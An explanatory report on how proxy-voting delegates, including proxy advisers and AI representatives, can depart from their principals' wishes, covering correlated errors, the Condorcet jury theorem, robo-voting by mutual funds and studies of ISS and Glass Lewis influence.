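# Do AI voting delegates follow their principals? Fidelity and correlated error

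## Voting through a delegate, and how to measure its errors

In proxy voting, one party casts a vote that belongs to another. Shareholders rely on it heavily. When someone owns shares through a mutual fund, for example, the fund's manager votes them. Some blockchain organisations similarly let members hand their votes to a representative. In recent years AI systems have begun to act as proxies, and a single system can vote for thousands of people at once.

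The principal is the person or fund whose vote is at stake, and the delegate is the person, firm or AI system that casts or decides that vote. A fund manager is a delegate of the fund's investors. A proxy adviser (a firm that researches shareholder ballots and recommends votes, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis) is in effect a delegate whenever a client copies its recommendations without reviewing them. It matters how often a delegate votes as its principal would have, and whether its mistakes affect many principals at once. A flaw in one fund manager's judgement misdirects some of one fund's votes, but the same flaw in an adviser or AI model with thousands of clients can change which side wins.

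### Why people hand over their votes

The most obvious reason to delegate a vote is the number of proposals. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas et al., 2024) gives the example of Project Catalyst, which funds community projects from the Cardano blockchain's shared treasury. It routinely receives more than a thousand proposals in a funding round, too many for an ordinary voter to study. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) describes a similar problem for small investors, who face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year and own too little of any company for reading them to be worthwhile.

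Political scientists use the term rational ignorance for voters' choice not to study a ballot when their vote is unlikely to matter. *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (Miller, 1994) traces the argument to Anthony Downs's work of 1957. A voter does all the work of studying a ballot, but the study changes the outcome only if the vote is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would differ if the voter switched sides. Suppose the better outcome is worth 1,000 dollars to a shareholder and the chance of being pivotal is one in 100,000. Studying the ballot is then worth at most a cent. A delegate reduces the effort of voting enough to make it worthwhile. But the same arithmetic applies to checking the delegate's work, so principals who delegate because they lack time will mostly not notice its errors.

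### What counts as voting the way the principal would

A vote can aggregate preferences or information. A ballot on whether a company should leave the weapons business mostly aggregates preferences, because it measures what the owners want. A ballot on a merger offer can aggregate information, because owners who all want the highest return may have seen different evidence about whether the offer is too low. Only information aggregation has a right answer that is independent of the voters. Many real ballots do both, which causes its own problems. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models an election in which one option is plainly better in some circumstances, voters' interests conflict in others, and nobody knows for certain which circumstances hold. Majority rule can then miss the plainly better option even with a very large electorate.

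Fidelity is the share of ballots on which a delegate votes as its principal would have voted. At 90 percent fidelity, the delegate votes differently from the principal on one ballot in ten. The total is accurate if the delegated votes produce the same result, and roughly the same margin, as the principals' own votes would have. When votes are weighted, the total must be weighted too. Fulay and colleagues weight each investor in a fund by the share of the fund's money that the investor put in, so an error on a large holder's vote counts for more.

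A delegate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose 5,200 principals favour a proposal and 4,800 oppose it, and the delegate casts 480 of the supporters' votes against and 480 of the opponents' votes for. The total is exactly right even though 960 people's votes were cast against their wishes. These errors don't change the result of that ballot, but they matter to anyone who wants to hold the delegate to account or whose votes are miscast ballot after ballot.

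The phrase "would have voted" is also ambiguous, because a shareholder may answer differently after two minutes than after two hours of reading. Fulay and colleagues distinguish "voting preference fidelity", how accurately a system captures and carries out people's preferences, from "preference quality", whether people would still hold those preferences after learning about the proposal and thinking it through. Miller defines a voter's true interest as the preference that he would have if he were completely informed. A delegate that aims at this informed preference is acting as a trustee, because it votes for what it judges to be in the principal's interest, whatever the principal says. Fidelity is measured against the principal's own vote because researchers can collect that vote, but not the one the principal would cast if better informed.

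A delegate's good record on the ballots a principal understands guarantees little about the rest. Amanatidis and colleagues prove this with an example of three voters and four proposals, of which one can win. If the voters had studied everything, all three would back the first proposal and only one would back the second. A delegate approves all four. Two voters see that it agrees with them on at least half of the proposals they know, and hand over their votes. The third voter, who knows the second proposal but not the first, votes directly and approves the second, which beats the first by three votes to two. In the worst cases, when voters demand agreement on more than half of what they know, a single delegate's result can fall short of the best possible by a factor that grows with the number of voters. This holds even if the delegate knows everyone's preferences and has none of its own.

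### Three delegates that are each right nine times in ten

Average fidelity doesn't show how a delegate's errors are distributed, which determines whether they change the result of a vote. Suppose that 5,200 of 10,000 principals would vote for a proposal and 4,800 against, and that they vote through one of three delegates. Each delegate casts 90 percent of votes correctly on average.

The scattered delegate has a one-in-ten chance of getting each vote wrong, independently of the others. On average, it records 4,680 of the 5,200 supporters correctly and wrongly counts 480 opponents as supporters, so the expected count is 5,160 in favour. The variance is 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 900, which gives a standard deviation of 30 votes. The count would have to fall more than five standard deviations below its expected value to lose the majority.

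The unison delegate makes no mistakes on nine ballots out of ten and flips every vote on the other. An AI system might behave this way if it handled plain proposals perfectly but misread any proposal worded as a double negative. The count is 5,200 on most ballots and 4,800 on the flipped ones.

On each ballot, the tilted delegate changes 1,000 "for" votes to "against" and none from "against" to "for", so it always reports 4,200 votes in favour.

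| Delegate | Pattern of errors | Votes counted "for" | How often the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Each vote errs separately, one chance in ten | About 5,160, give or take 30 | About once in 20 million ballots |
| Unison | All votes flip on one ballot in ten | 5,200, or 4,800 on a bad ballot | One ballot in ten |
| Tilted | 1,000 "for" votes become "against" | 4,200 | Always |

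The scattered and unison delegates have the same average count, 5,160, so averaging over many ballots would not distinguish them, but the spread around the average does. The unison and tilted delegates both make correlated errors, which are departures from principals' wishes that happen on the same ballots and in the same direction across many principals. The tilt is present on every ballot, so an observer who watches enough ballots will find it, while the unison delegate's flips are rare and happen all at once.

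The size of the true majority affects each delegate's reliability differently. If the principals had split 7,000 to 3,000, the tilted delegate would still have reported a majority in favour, 6,000 to 4,000, but a bad ballot with the unison delegate would still have reversed the result. The scattered delegate's random errors are harmless only when the margin is large relative to the noise. With 5,010 in favour, it gets the result wrong nearly four times in ten.

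Miller gives the general rule for scattered errors. If M is the majority's true share, p the chance that any one vote is cast correctly and M* the majority's expected share after errors, then (M* − ½)/(M − ½) = 2(p − ½). With M = 0.52 and p = 0.9, the majority keeps four fifths of its lead over one half, so its expected share is 51.6 percent, as in the example. The expected lead shrinks, but the majority stays ahead as long as p is above one half and is the same for both camps.

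That last condition is easy to break. Suppose a delegate gets 90 percent of supporters' votes right and 95 percent of opponents' votes. Its overall fidelity is 92.4 percent, better than any of the three above. But the expected count in favour is 4,680 plus 240, or 4,920, so the proposal that most principals wanted almost always fails. Improving accuracy for only one camp has made the total less accurate. This is why Miller sees unequal information as a greater danger to an electorate than low information as such.

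These calculations treat the 10,000 voters as the whole electorate. Usually they are a bloc within a larger electorate, and their delegate's errors change the outcome only when the bloc is pivotal. It is still useful to compare how far each delegate moves the margin from what the true votes would give. The unison delegate moves it by 800 votes on a bad ballot, and the tilted delegate moves it by 2,000.

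### Condorcet's theorem and the number of independent votes

The other job of a vote is to pool information, and the classic result on this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent in a group of 101.

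Miller, who taught political science, tested the theorem on 127 multiple-choice exams from his own classes. He graded an imaginary student who always gave the class's most popular answer. The imaginary student scored 87 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average real student, and beat the class average on every exam. But the theorem failed on some questions, where many students chose the same attractive wrong option. When Miller reused those questions in later semesters, many of the new students chose that option too.

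Votes can be correlated even when voters don't communicate, because the same witness, textbook or habits of thought can influence several of them. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury with common evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches but does not exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads one time in ten, a jury of a million errs about one time in ten, as the unison delegate does.

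A simple formula turns correlation into a head count. Let n be the number of votes and r the average correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide. When n independent votes are averaged, the variance of the average is the variance of one vote divided by n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)r. So n correlated votes are as informative as

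n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.1 the answer is about 10. Raising n to a million leaves it at 10, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/r. Even r = 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two voters, reduces 10,000 votes to 99.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling and applies it to language models, finding that nine of them were worth about two independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

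The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies from ballot to ballot. For 10,000 votes at 90 percent fidelity, that share has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points if errors are independent and about 9.5 points if r is 0.1. When all the principals want the same thing, the result shifts by the same amount as that share. When they are split, the effect also depends on the direction of the errors. Errors largely cancel if they occur at the same rate in both camps, but not if they push all the delegates toward the same option.

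Researchers have long studied how much correlation a group can tolerate. An early treatment, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991; published as a journal article in 1992), describes dependence through the correlations between pairs of voters. Kaniovski (2008) found that positive correlation lowers a jury's chance of being right and negative correlation raises it, and that adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it worse until it passes a certain size. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) has the most hopeful result. It shows that with a suitable voting rule, a large group still reaches the correct answer despite significant correlation, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. This can happen when voters influence each other through a social network. The condition fits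 poorly when 10,000 people share one delegate, because each new principal brings in the same errors as the last.

### How shared advice harms each job

When a vote is meant to pool information, the harm is that one opinion replaces many. If 101 shareholders are each right 60 percent of the time on independent evidence, and an adviser is right 75 percent of the time, any single shareholder does better by following the adviser. But if all of them follow, the vote is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if they all voted on their own evidence. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) models shareholders who choose whether to pay for research or for the adviser's recommendation. When the advice is of low quality, they rely on it too much and do too little research. An earlier version (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) showed that decisions can get worse even if the adviser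 knows more than any shareholder and has no conflict of interest.

The comparison depends on what the shareholders would have done without the adviser. If they would have done no research, following someone who is right 75 percent of the time is a clear gain. *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions* (Buechel, 2026) starts from a similar case. The company's board knows at least as much as any one shareholder, so shareholders without an adviser approve whatever the board proposes. An adviser who disagrees with the board gives some shareholders a reason to investigate, and under certain conditions the votes improve. This doesn't help shareholders who follow one adviser on practically every ballot, which researchers call robo-voting, because they don't treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate.

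When the purpose of a vote is to add up preferences, voters don't need independent evidence, and an adviser can do harm even with every fact right. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) models investors who differ in how much they care about financial and social returns. Competing advisers tailor their advice to the average investor, and the result can differ from what fully informed investors would have chosen. Shareholders' own research would not fix this if they still voted according to the average investor's values. They need advice that varies with their values.

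### Why similar votes prove little

Measuring a delegate's errors requires comparing its votes with its principals' preferences, because delegated votes may agree simply because the principals do. Suppose a delegate casts all 10,000 of its principals' votes in favour of reappointing a company's auditor. If 9,700 principals wanted that, the delegate was wrong about 3 percent of them. If it cast the same unanimous vote on a proposal that 5,200 principals supported and 4,800 opposed, it would be wrong about 48 percent. The votes alone would look the same in both cases, but the second is a clear instance of homogenization, in which votes become more alike than the preferences behind them.

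The test is to compare each delegated vote with the principal's own vote on the same ballot and record both the error and its direction. Kohli's study of language models takes this approach to questions that have correct answers. It compares every model with a reference answer and correlates the errors, so models that agree because they are all correct do not count as correlated. For votes, the reference has to come from the principals. Fulay and colleagues propose collecting shareholders' own votes on existing proposals and checking how well an AI representative predicts them. Their formula for adding up the predictions by shareholding would work equally well for comparing the predicted total with the actual one.

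Such a test needs many ballots more than many people. When errors are made in unison, they all fall on the same ballots, so 10,000 participants voting on one proposal give hardly more evidence about them than a handful would. A trial of the unison delegate on 20 proposals would have a 12 percent chance of including no bad ballot, in which case the delegate would get a perfect score.

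## How closely funds follow proxy advisers

American mutual funds have had to publish their votes since 2003, which has created a long public record of large-scale delegation. Researchers can see how often a fund's manager voted as a proxy adviser recommended, but not what the fund's investors wanted, because funds have rarely asked them. The record is therefore a poor guide to fidelity, though it gives a good indication of how many votes would go wrong together if an adviser made a mistake.

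### From the ballot to the public record

About 30 to 50 days before its annual meeting, a company usually sends shareholders a proxy statement listing the items up for a vote. ISS and Glass Lewis study the items and send their clients a report with a recommendation on each. Most items are routine, such as re-electing an unopposed director or approving the auditor. The more contentious ones include mergers, shareholder proposals and say-on-pay, an advisory vote on executives' pay.

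The advisers also supply the software that clients vote with. In a working paper, Shu (2020) names three dominant platforms: ISS's ProxyExchange, Glass Lewis's Viewpoint, and ProxyEdge, which belongs to the financial technology company Broadridge. Rose, a law professor who studied robo-voting for the Manhattan Institute think tank in 2021, describes two features of the advisers' platforms. With pre-population, the adviser fills in the client's ballot, following either its own recommendations or the client's custom policy. With automatic submission, the platform also submits the ballot, so a manager who uses both features can vote at a whole season of annual meetings without reading a proposal.

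Shu cites a survey of more than a hundred companies in which about 20 percent of the total vote came in within three business days of ISS's recommendation. A company that finds a factual error in ISS's report has little time to reply before those votes are cast.

Finally, by the end of August each year, a fund discloses its votes by filing Form N-PX with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The form lists each item and how the fund voted. The voting platforms usually prepare it too.

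The choice of platform seems to affect votes even when the advice is the same. *The proxy advisory industry* (Shu, 2024) examines investors who subscribe to both advisers. Those who vote through ISS's system agree with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those who vote through Glass Lewis's system agree with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Both groups can read both reports, so access to information doesn't explain the gap. The pre-filled ballot may explain it, but funds may also choose the software of the adviser whose views they already prefer.

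In 2019 the SEC considered disabling pre-filled votes on contested items, but it decided against this in 2020, citing time pressure and costs for clients. Its guidance instead suggested that managers check a sample of their pre-filled votes and analyse contested items more closely. The securities laws also impose disclosure duties on large shareholders who act together as a group. In December 2025 Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested that funds relying on one adviser for their voting decisions might, in some circumstances, count as such a group, according to *Robo-Voting* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

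### Why funds vote on everything

Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, voted on nearly 169,000 items in 2018. Few investors would choose to vote that much, but the SEC has said since 2003 that a mutual fund has both a right and an obligation to vote its shares. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (2018), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that institutions vote 91 percent of their shares, while individual investors, who have no such duty, vote 29 percent.

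Regulation also made it safer to rely on an adviser. In 2004 SEC staff sent letters to ISS and a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones, that let a manager address a conflict of interest by voting as an independent third party recommended. Critics argued that this encouraged managers to lean on advisers too heavily, and the staff withdrew the letters in 2018. Mercatus Center's *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful* attributes much of the demand for advice to rules like these. But Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors*, point out that funds might buy advice because it is good or because it is a cheap way to comply, and that nobody has established which.

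*Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) compares mutual funds with investors who may decline to vote, using say-on-pay votes at 7,021 annual meetings between 2023 and 2025. A new SEC rule required hedge funds, private wealth managers and other institutions to disclose these votes, though most of them still have no duty to vote. Only 44 percent of these institutions voted, and a third had a stated policy of never voting. Those that voted on small holdings backed management 5 percentage points more often than mutual funds did. Among private wealth managers, 63 percent practically always voted with management.

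The explanation Iliev and Lowry propose is that each kind of investor has a different cheap option. Let S be the value of an investor's holding in a company, p the chance that research uncovers a problem, v the proportion by which a vote against management would then raise the company's value, and C the cost of the research. Research pays roughly when

v × S × p > C.

With v at 1 percent and p at 20 percent, research on a 5 million dollar holding earns 10,000 dollars on average, and research on a 100,000 dollar holding earns 200. The formula ignores how rarely one investor's vote decides the outcome, so in practice the holding has to be much larger to cover the cost of research. When research costs more than it earns, a hedge fund can abstain or vote with management, but a mutual fund has to vote, and following ISS is cheap and easy to defend as a careful choice.

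Hedge funds and wealth managers differ from mutual funds in their clients and strategies as well as their legal duties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those duties. But the pattern among mutual funds fits the same explanation. *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that over 25 percent of funds relied almost entirely on ISS, and that funds relied on it less when they had more to gain from research or could do it at lower cost.

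### How many funds copy their adviser

Counting the funds that copy their adviser requires knowing who the adviser is, and funds generally don't disclose this. Measuring every fund against ISS would make a fund that copies Glass Lewis look independent. Shu inferred funds' advisers from their Form N-PX filings. The SEC didn't prescribe a layout for the form or standard wording for the proposals, so each adviser's voting platform produced its own. For one proposal at Apple's 2019 meeting, BlackRock's filing has "Disclose Board Diversity and Qualification", while JP Morgan's has "A shareholder proposal entitled True Diversity Board Policy". Shu matched the filings to the wording and layout on websites where ISS and Glass Lewis display some clients' votes.

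The match shows which platform a fund uses more reliably than whose advice it gets. A large fund may vote through one adviser's system but buy research from both, and Vanguard buys from both but has its own filing format. Shu later checked the matches against funds' prospectuses, which often name the adviser. Glass Lewis's recommendations weren't public, so Shu obtained them through a public records request to a large public pension fund that subscribed to them.

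Matsusaka and Shu (2023), in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, applied this method to over 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast between 2008 and 2021. They grouped the funds into families, such as all the funds that one company manages, because the family usually chooses the adviser. A family counted as a robo-voter in a given year if at least 99 percent of its votes matched one source's recommendations. In 2021, 33 percent of families met that test: 22 percent followed ISS, 4 percent followed Glass Lewis and 6 percent followed the company's management (the parts don't add up to 33 because of rounding). With a cutoff of 99.9 percent, 20 percent of families counted as robo-voters. Robo-voting was about as common among ISS's clients (35 percent) as among Glass Lewis's (33 percent). It became more common between 2009 and 2013 and has been roughly stable since.

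These families are mostly small. Robo-voters cast only about 2 percent of votes in recent years. In 2021, followers of ISS cast 1.1 percent, followers of Glass Lewis 0.2 percent and followers of management 0.1 percent. Matsusaka and Shu found that the winning margin was smaller than the robo-voted share in under 2 percent of elections, so robo-voters could seldom have changed the outcome.

That comparison is approximate. If the margin is the gap between the two sides, switching 2 percent of the votes closes a gap of 4 points, so the test misses some elections that robo-voters could have reversed. On the other hand, it treats the followers of ISS, Glass Lewis and management as a single bloc, although they often vote against each other. Correcting for both problems is unlikely to make robo-voters decisive in most elections, because most aren't close.

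The larger uncertainty comes from investors missing from the data. Matsusaka and Shu leave out pension funds, where they suspect robo-voting is substantial. Rose's examples support that suspicion. The Teacher Retirement System of Texas voted with ISS 100 percent of the time, under a policy that makes the adviser its voting agent, and the New Mexico Educational Retirement Board did so 99.8 percent of the time in 2020. Mutual funds also cast a minority of institutional votes. According to Iliev and Lowry, they cast say-on-pay votes on $9 trillion of shares in 2025, compared with $22 trillion for other institutions. Many of those other institutions follow management rather than an adviser, so the robo-voting rate among mutual funds can't simply be applied to them.

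Matsusaka and Shu also warn about partial robo-voting. A fund might study mergers and contested elections itself and follow the adviser on everything else. If it disagreed with the adviser on more than 1 percent of its votes, it wouldn't count as a robo-voter, even though it never looked at most of its ballots. Robo-voters can be pivotal only in close elections, which may be the ones that matter most.

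### What an agreement rate shows

The best-known figure in the political debate is larger but comes from a less careful test. In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), Timothy Doyle of the American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a business-funded group that criticises proxy advisers, counted 175 asset managers, together managing over 5 trillion dollars, that voted with ISS's recommendations more than 95 percent of the time. Doyle took this as evidence that many managers were letting ISS decide their votes.

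An agreement rate of 95 percent is weak evidence of copying when most ballots are uncontroversial. Shu found that ISS and management agreed on 89 percent of director elections. Suppose a fund votes on 1,000 items, and ISS sides with management on 890 and against it on 110. A fund that always backs management without reading ISS reports agrees with ISS 89 percent of the time. A fund that tosses a coin on the 110 contested items and backs management on the rest agrees with ISS about 94.5 percent of the time. A fund could side with management on 49 of the contested items and still pass the 95 percent test. It could do so on 10 items at the 99 percent cutoff and on only one at 99.9 percent.

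Larcker and Tayan reproduce figures from Iliev and Lowry's 2015 study that show the same effect in real votes.

| Type of ballot | ISS sided with management | Funds voted with management | Funds voted with ISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director elections | 93.0% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Pay | 69.1% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Governance | 39.2% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| Shareholder proposals that ISS always backed | 0.0% | 39.6% | 60.3% |

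Director elections make up 82 percent of these votes. Averaged over all four types, funds voted with ISS 90 percent of the time and with management 89 percent of the time, so the overall rate can't show which they were following. The difference appears only on governance and shareholder proposals, where funds voted with ISS 15 to 21 percentage points more often than with management. In Shu's working paper, funds similarly agreed with ISS on over 90 percent of all votes, but on only 52 percent of those where ISS and management disagreed.

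A fund can vote with ISS most of the time without copying it. Vanguard voted with ISS 94 percent of the time across almost 800,000 proposals, just short of the ACCF cutoff. But it also voted with Glass Lewis 86 percent of the time, and its own team decides how to vote. AQR, an investment manager that Doyle singled out, agreed with ISS on 99.9 percent of all items. Shu found 97.5 percent agreement on contested items alone, so AQR sometimes went against ISS.

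The count of robo-voters and their assets therefore depends heavily on the test.

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACCF | Over 95% agreement with ISS | 175 managers, over $5 trillion |
| ACCF, stricter cutoff | 99% agreement with ISS | 82 managers, over $1.3 trillion |
| Rose, for 2020 | At least 99.5% agreement with an adviser's "for" recommendations | 114 institutions, $5.0 trillion |
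| Shu, for 2017 | Over 99.9% agreement with ISS where it opposed management | 31 fund families, $213 billion |

Rose's cutoff is high, but the test counts only cases in which the adviser recommended voting "for", so an investor that voted "for" on everything would pass. The estimate of robo-voters' assets also depends on a few large institutions. In Larcker and Tayan's table of Rose's data, lowering the cutoff from 99.9 to 99.8 percent adds 25 institutions and about $2.8 trillion in assets. Assets are a poor measure of voting power because a manager's total can include bonds and other holdings that carry no vote. Matsusaka and Shu's count of votes cast is more useful for judging whether robo-voters decide elections.

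The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, uses the same routine ballots to argue the opposite, that fund advisers don't automatically follow anyone. *Funds and Proxy Voting* reports that 81 percent of management proposals are routine and that funds' votes diverge from ISS's recommendations. The large share of routine proposals is a good reason to distrust high agreement rates. But the institute's conclusion doesn't follow, because an average across all funds can diverge from ISS even when a third of fund families copy a single source.

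Such tests are becoming harder to run because ISS has stopped supplying its recommendations to research databases. For their 2026 study, Iliev and Lowry used recommendations that Jonathon Zytnick had inferred from the votes of investors known to follow ISS. The inferred recommendations matched ISS's actual ones 99.6 percent of the time in the years when the actual ones were available.

### How many votes a recommendation moves

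ISS and shareholders may oppose the same pay plan because they independently reached the same judgement. To measure ISS's influence, a researcher needs to compare companies that are alike except for ISS's recommendation.

*The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) identifies comparable companies using a rule that ISS applied to say-on-pay votes in 2010 and 2011. ISS compared a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the median for its industry peers, and studied the pay plan in depth only if the returns fell below that median. A company just below the median was thus almost the same as one just above it, but faced more scrutiny. Malenko's (2016) summary of the article reports that the chance of a negative recommendation rose from 10 percent just above the median to 25 percent just below it.

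This method, called a regression discontinuity design, attributes a sudden change in shareholders' support at the line to ISS, because nothing else should change there. Crossing the line changes the likelihood of a negative recommendation by only 15 points, so the effect of a recommendation is the change in support divided by 0.15. A negative recommendation was estimated to reduce support by 25 points, which implies that average support would be about 3.75 points lower just below the line than just above it.

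Malenko and Shen checked the assumption in several ways. Support didn't jump at the same line in samples where ISS hadn't used the rule, or at arbitrary lines placed elsewhere. Executive pay and other company characteristics changed smoothly across the line, and there was no sign that companies had manipulated their returns to get above it. The effect was stronger at companies whose institutional owners were more dispersed, held small stakes or traded often, and who therefore had the least reason to do their own research. The estimate covers only companies near the line, on one kind of vote, in two years. Simpler comparisons over other years and companies gave similar figures, which suggests that the estimate holds more widely, provided those comparisons have no large hidden bias.

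Shu measured influence differently, by comparing how an adviser's clients and other investors voted on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Because a fund might choose an adviser whose views it already shares, Shu also followed 32 fund families that joined ISS's platform and 46 that left it. On contested proposals, agreement with ISS rose by 15 points after a family joined and fell by 19 after a family left. This rules out constant differences between families as the explanation, but a family may have switched advisers because its views on governance had changed.

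Shu's review of earlier work includes one study that estimated ISS's effect at only 6 to 10 percent of votes and several that estimated it at 19 to 25 percent. Malenko and Shen's result is at the top of that range, but their method deals best with the problem of shared judgement.

### Why few robo-voters can go with large influence

Robo-voters cast 2 percent of votes, while an ISS recommendation moves 25 percent of votes. These figures are compatible because robo-voters follow one source on practically everything, whereas ISS's influence includes any vote its recommendation changes, even if the investor often ignores ISS.

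Suppose investors with 30 percent of the votes at a company back management unless ISS objects, and follow its objections four times in five. An objection then lowers support for management by 24 percentage points. If ISS objects to 110 of 1,000 items in a year, each of these investors departs from its advice on 22 and agrees with it 97.8 percent of the time, too low to count as a robo-voter at the 99 percent cutoff. ISS's robo-voters cast another 1 percent of votes, which brings the total effect to 25 points.

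The studies also cover different voters and ballots. Matsusaka and Shu counted mutual funds' votes in all kinds of elections, most of them one-sided. Malenko and Shen estimated how a negative recommendation, which only 12.7 percent of the companies in their sample received, affects all shareholders' votes. A pay plan with 92 percent support still passes easily after losing 25 points, but the company is likely to alter it, because 33 percent of votes are now against it and companies tend to treat opposition above 20 percent as a serious rebuke. Counting reversed elections therefore understates an adviser's power over companies.

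The influence figure is the more useful one for correlated error. In the earlier example of 10,000 principals, the unison delegate moved the margin by 800 votes on a bad ballot. A mistaken negative recommendation that turned 25 percent of 10,000 votes from "for" to "against" would move the margin by 5,000.

An adviser can also err by failing to object. BlackRock's head of corporate governance once said that its analysts don't comb through every shareholder proposal, and that the company assigns an analyst once an adviser has identified an issue. Shu found that clients with more ballots were more influenced by ISS when it agreed with management, but no more influenced when it disagreed. This fits the idea that large funds rely on advisers to flag problems. If an adviser misses one, even funds that would have researched it and voted independently are likely to approve the proposal. The regression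 discontinuity can't detect such misses, because it compares only companies that ISS opposed with companies that it supported.

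## Whether following advice produced informed votes

A fund that copies its adviser might still vote as it would have after studying the ballot. Proxy advice is meant to spare funds the work of studying ballots, and if it succeeds, even robo-voting has high fidelity. Agreement rates can't show whether it succeeds, because they don't measure how the fund would have voted with more information.

### Estimating the vote a fund would have cast

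Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, used the votes of funds that had done their own reading to estimate how other funds would have voted if they had been informed. They identified the informed funds from the server logs of Edgar, the SEC's public database of company filings. The logs record each download with a partly masked internet address, which they unmasked and matched to fund companies. They counted a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement before the meeting. Their sample covers more than 6 million votes by 155 fund families on 305,709 non-routine items between 2004 and 2017.

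The baseline is funds that had no adviser and did not download the proxy statement. The effect of information is the difference between their votes and those of funds that downloaded the statement but had no adviser, and the effect of advice is the difference between their votes and those of an adviser's clients. If advice is a good substitute for study, both effects should move votes in the same direction. The method doesn't assume that funds want the highest return, so it also works for funds with social goals.

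The table gives the estimated share of funds voting in favour on four kinds of proposal, before any controls for differences between funds.

| Proposal | No adviser, no download | Downloaded the proxy statement | ISS client | Glass Lewis client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose political lobbying | 26% | 13% | 40% | 22% |
| Let shareholders call special meetings | 70% | 61% | 82% | 62% |
| Adopt or report on sustainability policies | 24% | 18% | 37% | 27% |
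| Require an independent board chair | 47% | 33% | 40% | 40% |

Funds that read the proxy statement tended to support lobbying proposals less, while funds advised by ISS tended to support them more. Glass Lewis's clients moved part of the way toward the informed vote. Across the ten common topics Matsusaka and Shu examined, informed funds were less supportive than uninformed ones on nine, and ISS's clients moved in the opposite direction from informed funds on seven.

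The pattern is much weaker across all items. ISS's advice pointed the same way as information on 47 percent of items and Glass Lewis's on 54 percent, where 50 percent would suggest no relationship. The percentages are the same for director elections, which make up about 86 percent of the votes. With so many items, both figures differ from 50 percent by more than chance would explain, but neither adviser's clients voted much like informed funds. The 50 percent mark is only approximate because the effects of information and advice are both measured against the same group of uninformed funds. A chance dip in that group's support makes both seem to raise support. The gap between the two advisers is therefore more reliable than the distance of either from 50 percent.

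### Checking for other explanations

Funds that look up a company may differ from other funds in ways that affect their votes. For example, they are larger and hold on average 2 percent of the company's shares, compared with 0.6 percent for uninformed funds. Matsusaka and Shu therefore repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. Across the ten topics, support was 14 percentage points lower among funds that downloaded the proxy statement. The gap was 8 points when they compared only votes on the same item, and 13 when they compared each fund family only with itself in the same year. With both restrictions it was 3 points, and it was statistically significant on only four topics. So most of the original gap seems to reflect which funds do research and on which proposals, rather than what they read. Matsusaka and Shu point out that the strictest comparison also removes real differences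 in knowledge, since a large fund may be better informed about everything it owns.

Another possibility is that a fund with business ties to a company visits Edgar to find out what management wants. Funds that downloaded the proxy statement sided with management 9 percentage points more often on shareholder proposals. But there was no detectable difference on management's own proposals or on director elections, where a fund trying to please management would also be expected to support it more often.

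Matsusaka and Shu also looked for circumstances that change how likely a fund is to read a proxy statement without changing the merits of a given proposal. They used whether the meeting fell in the busy season from April to June, whether the ballot had another contentious item, and how many items it had. All three tests indicated that reading lowers support, but two of the estimates imply that it lowers the chance of a "for" vote by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The tests are some evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

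A similar check also found an effect of advice. Within the same fund and year, ISS's clients were 36 points more likely to support a proposal on the ten topics if ISS backed it, and the figure was 20 points for Glass Lewis.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of whether a fund was informed. A download shows that somebody at the firm opened the proxy statement, but not which proposals that person read, and the person may have been a stock analyst with no part in voting. Funds without a download may have read the same document on Bloomberg or the company's website. Matsusaka and Shu argue that such mistakes blur the groups and make an effect harder to find, which is true if the mistakes are random. But they can't observe how an adviser's client would have voted if informed, so they infer it from other, mostly larger funds. The study can show that advice tilts votes in one direction, but not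 how often any one fund's vote was wrong. It also treats the fund, rather than its investors, as the principal.

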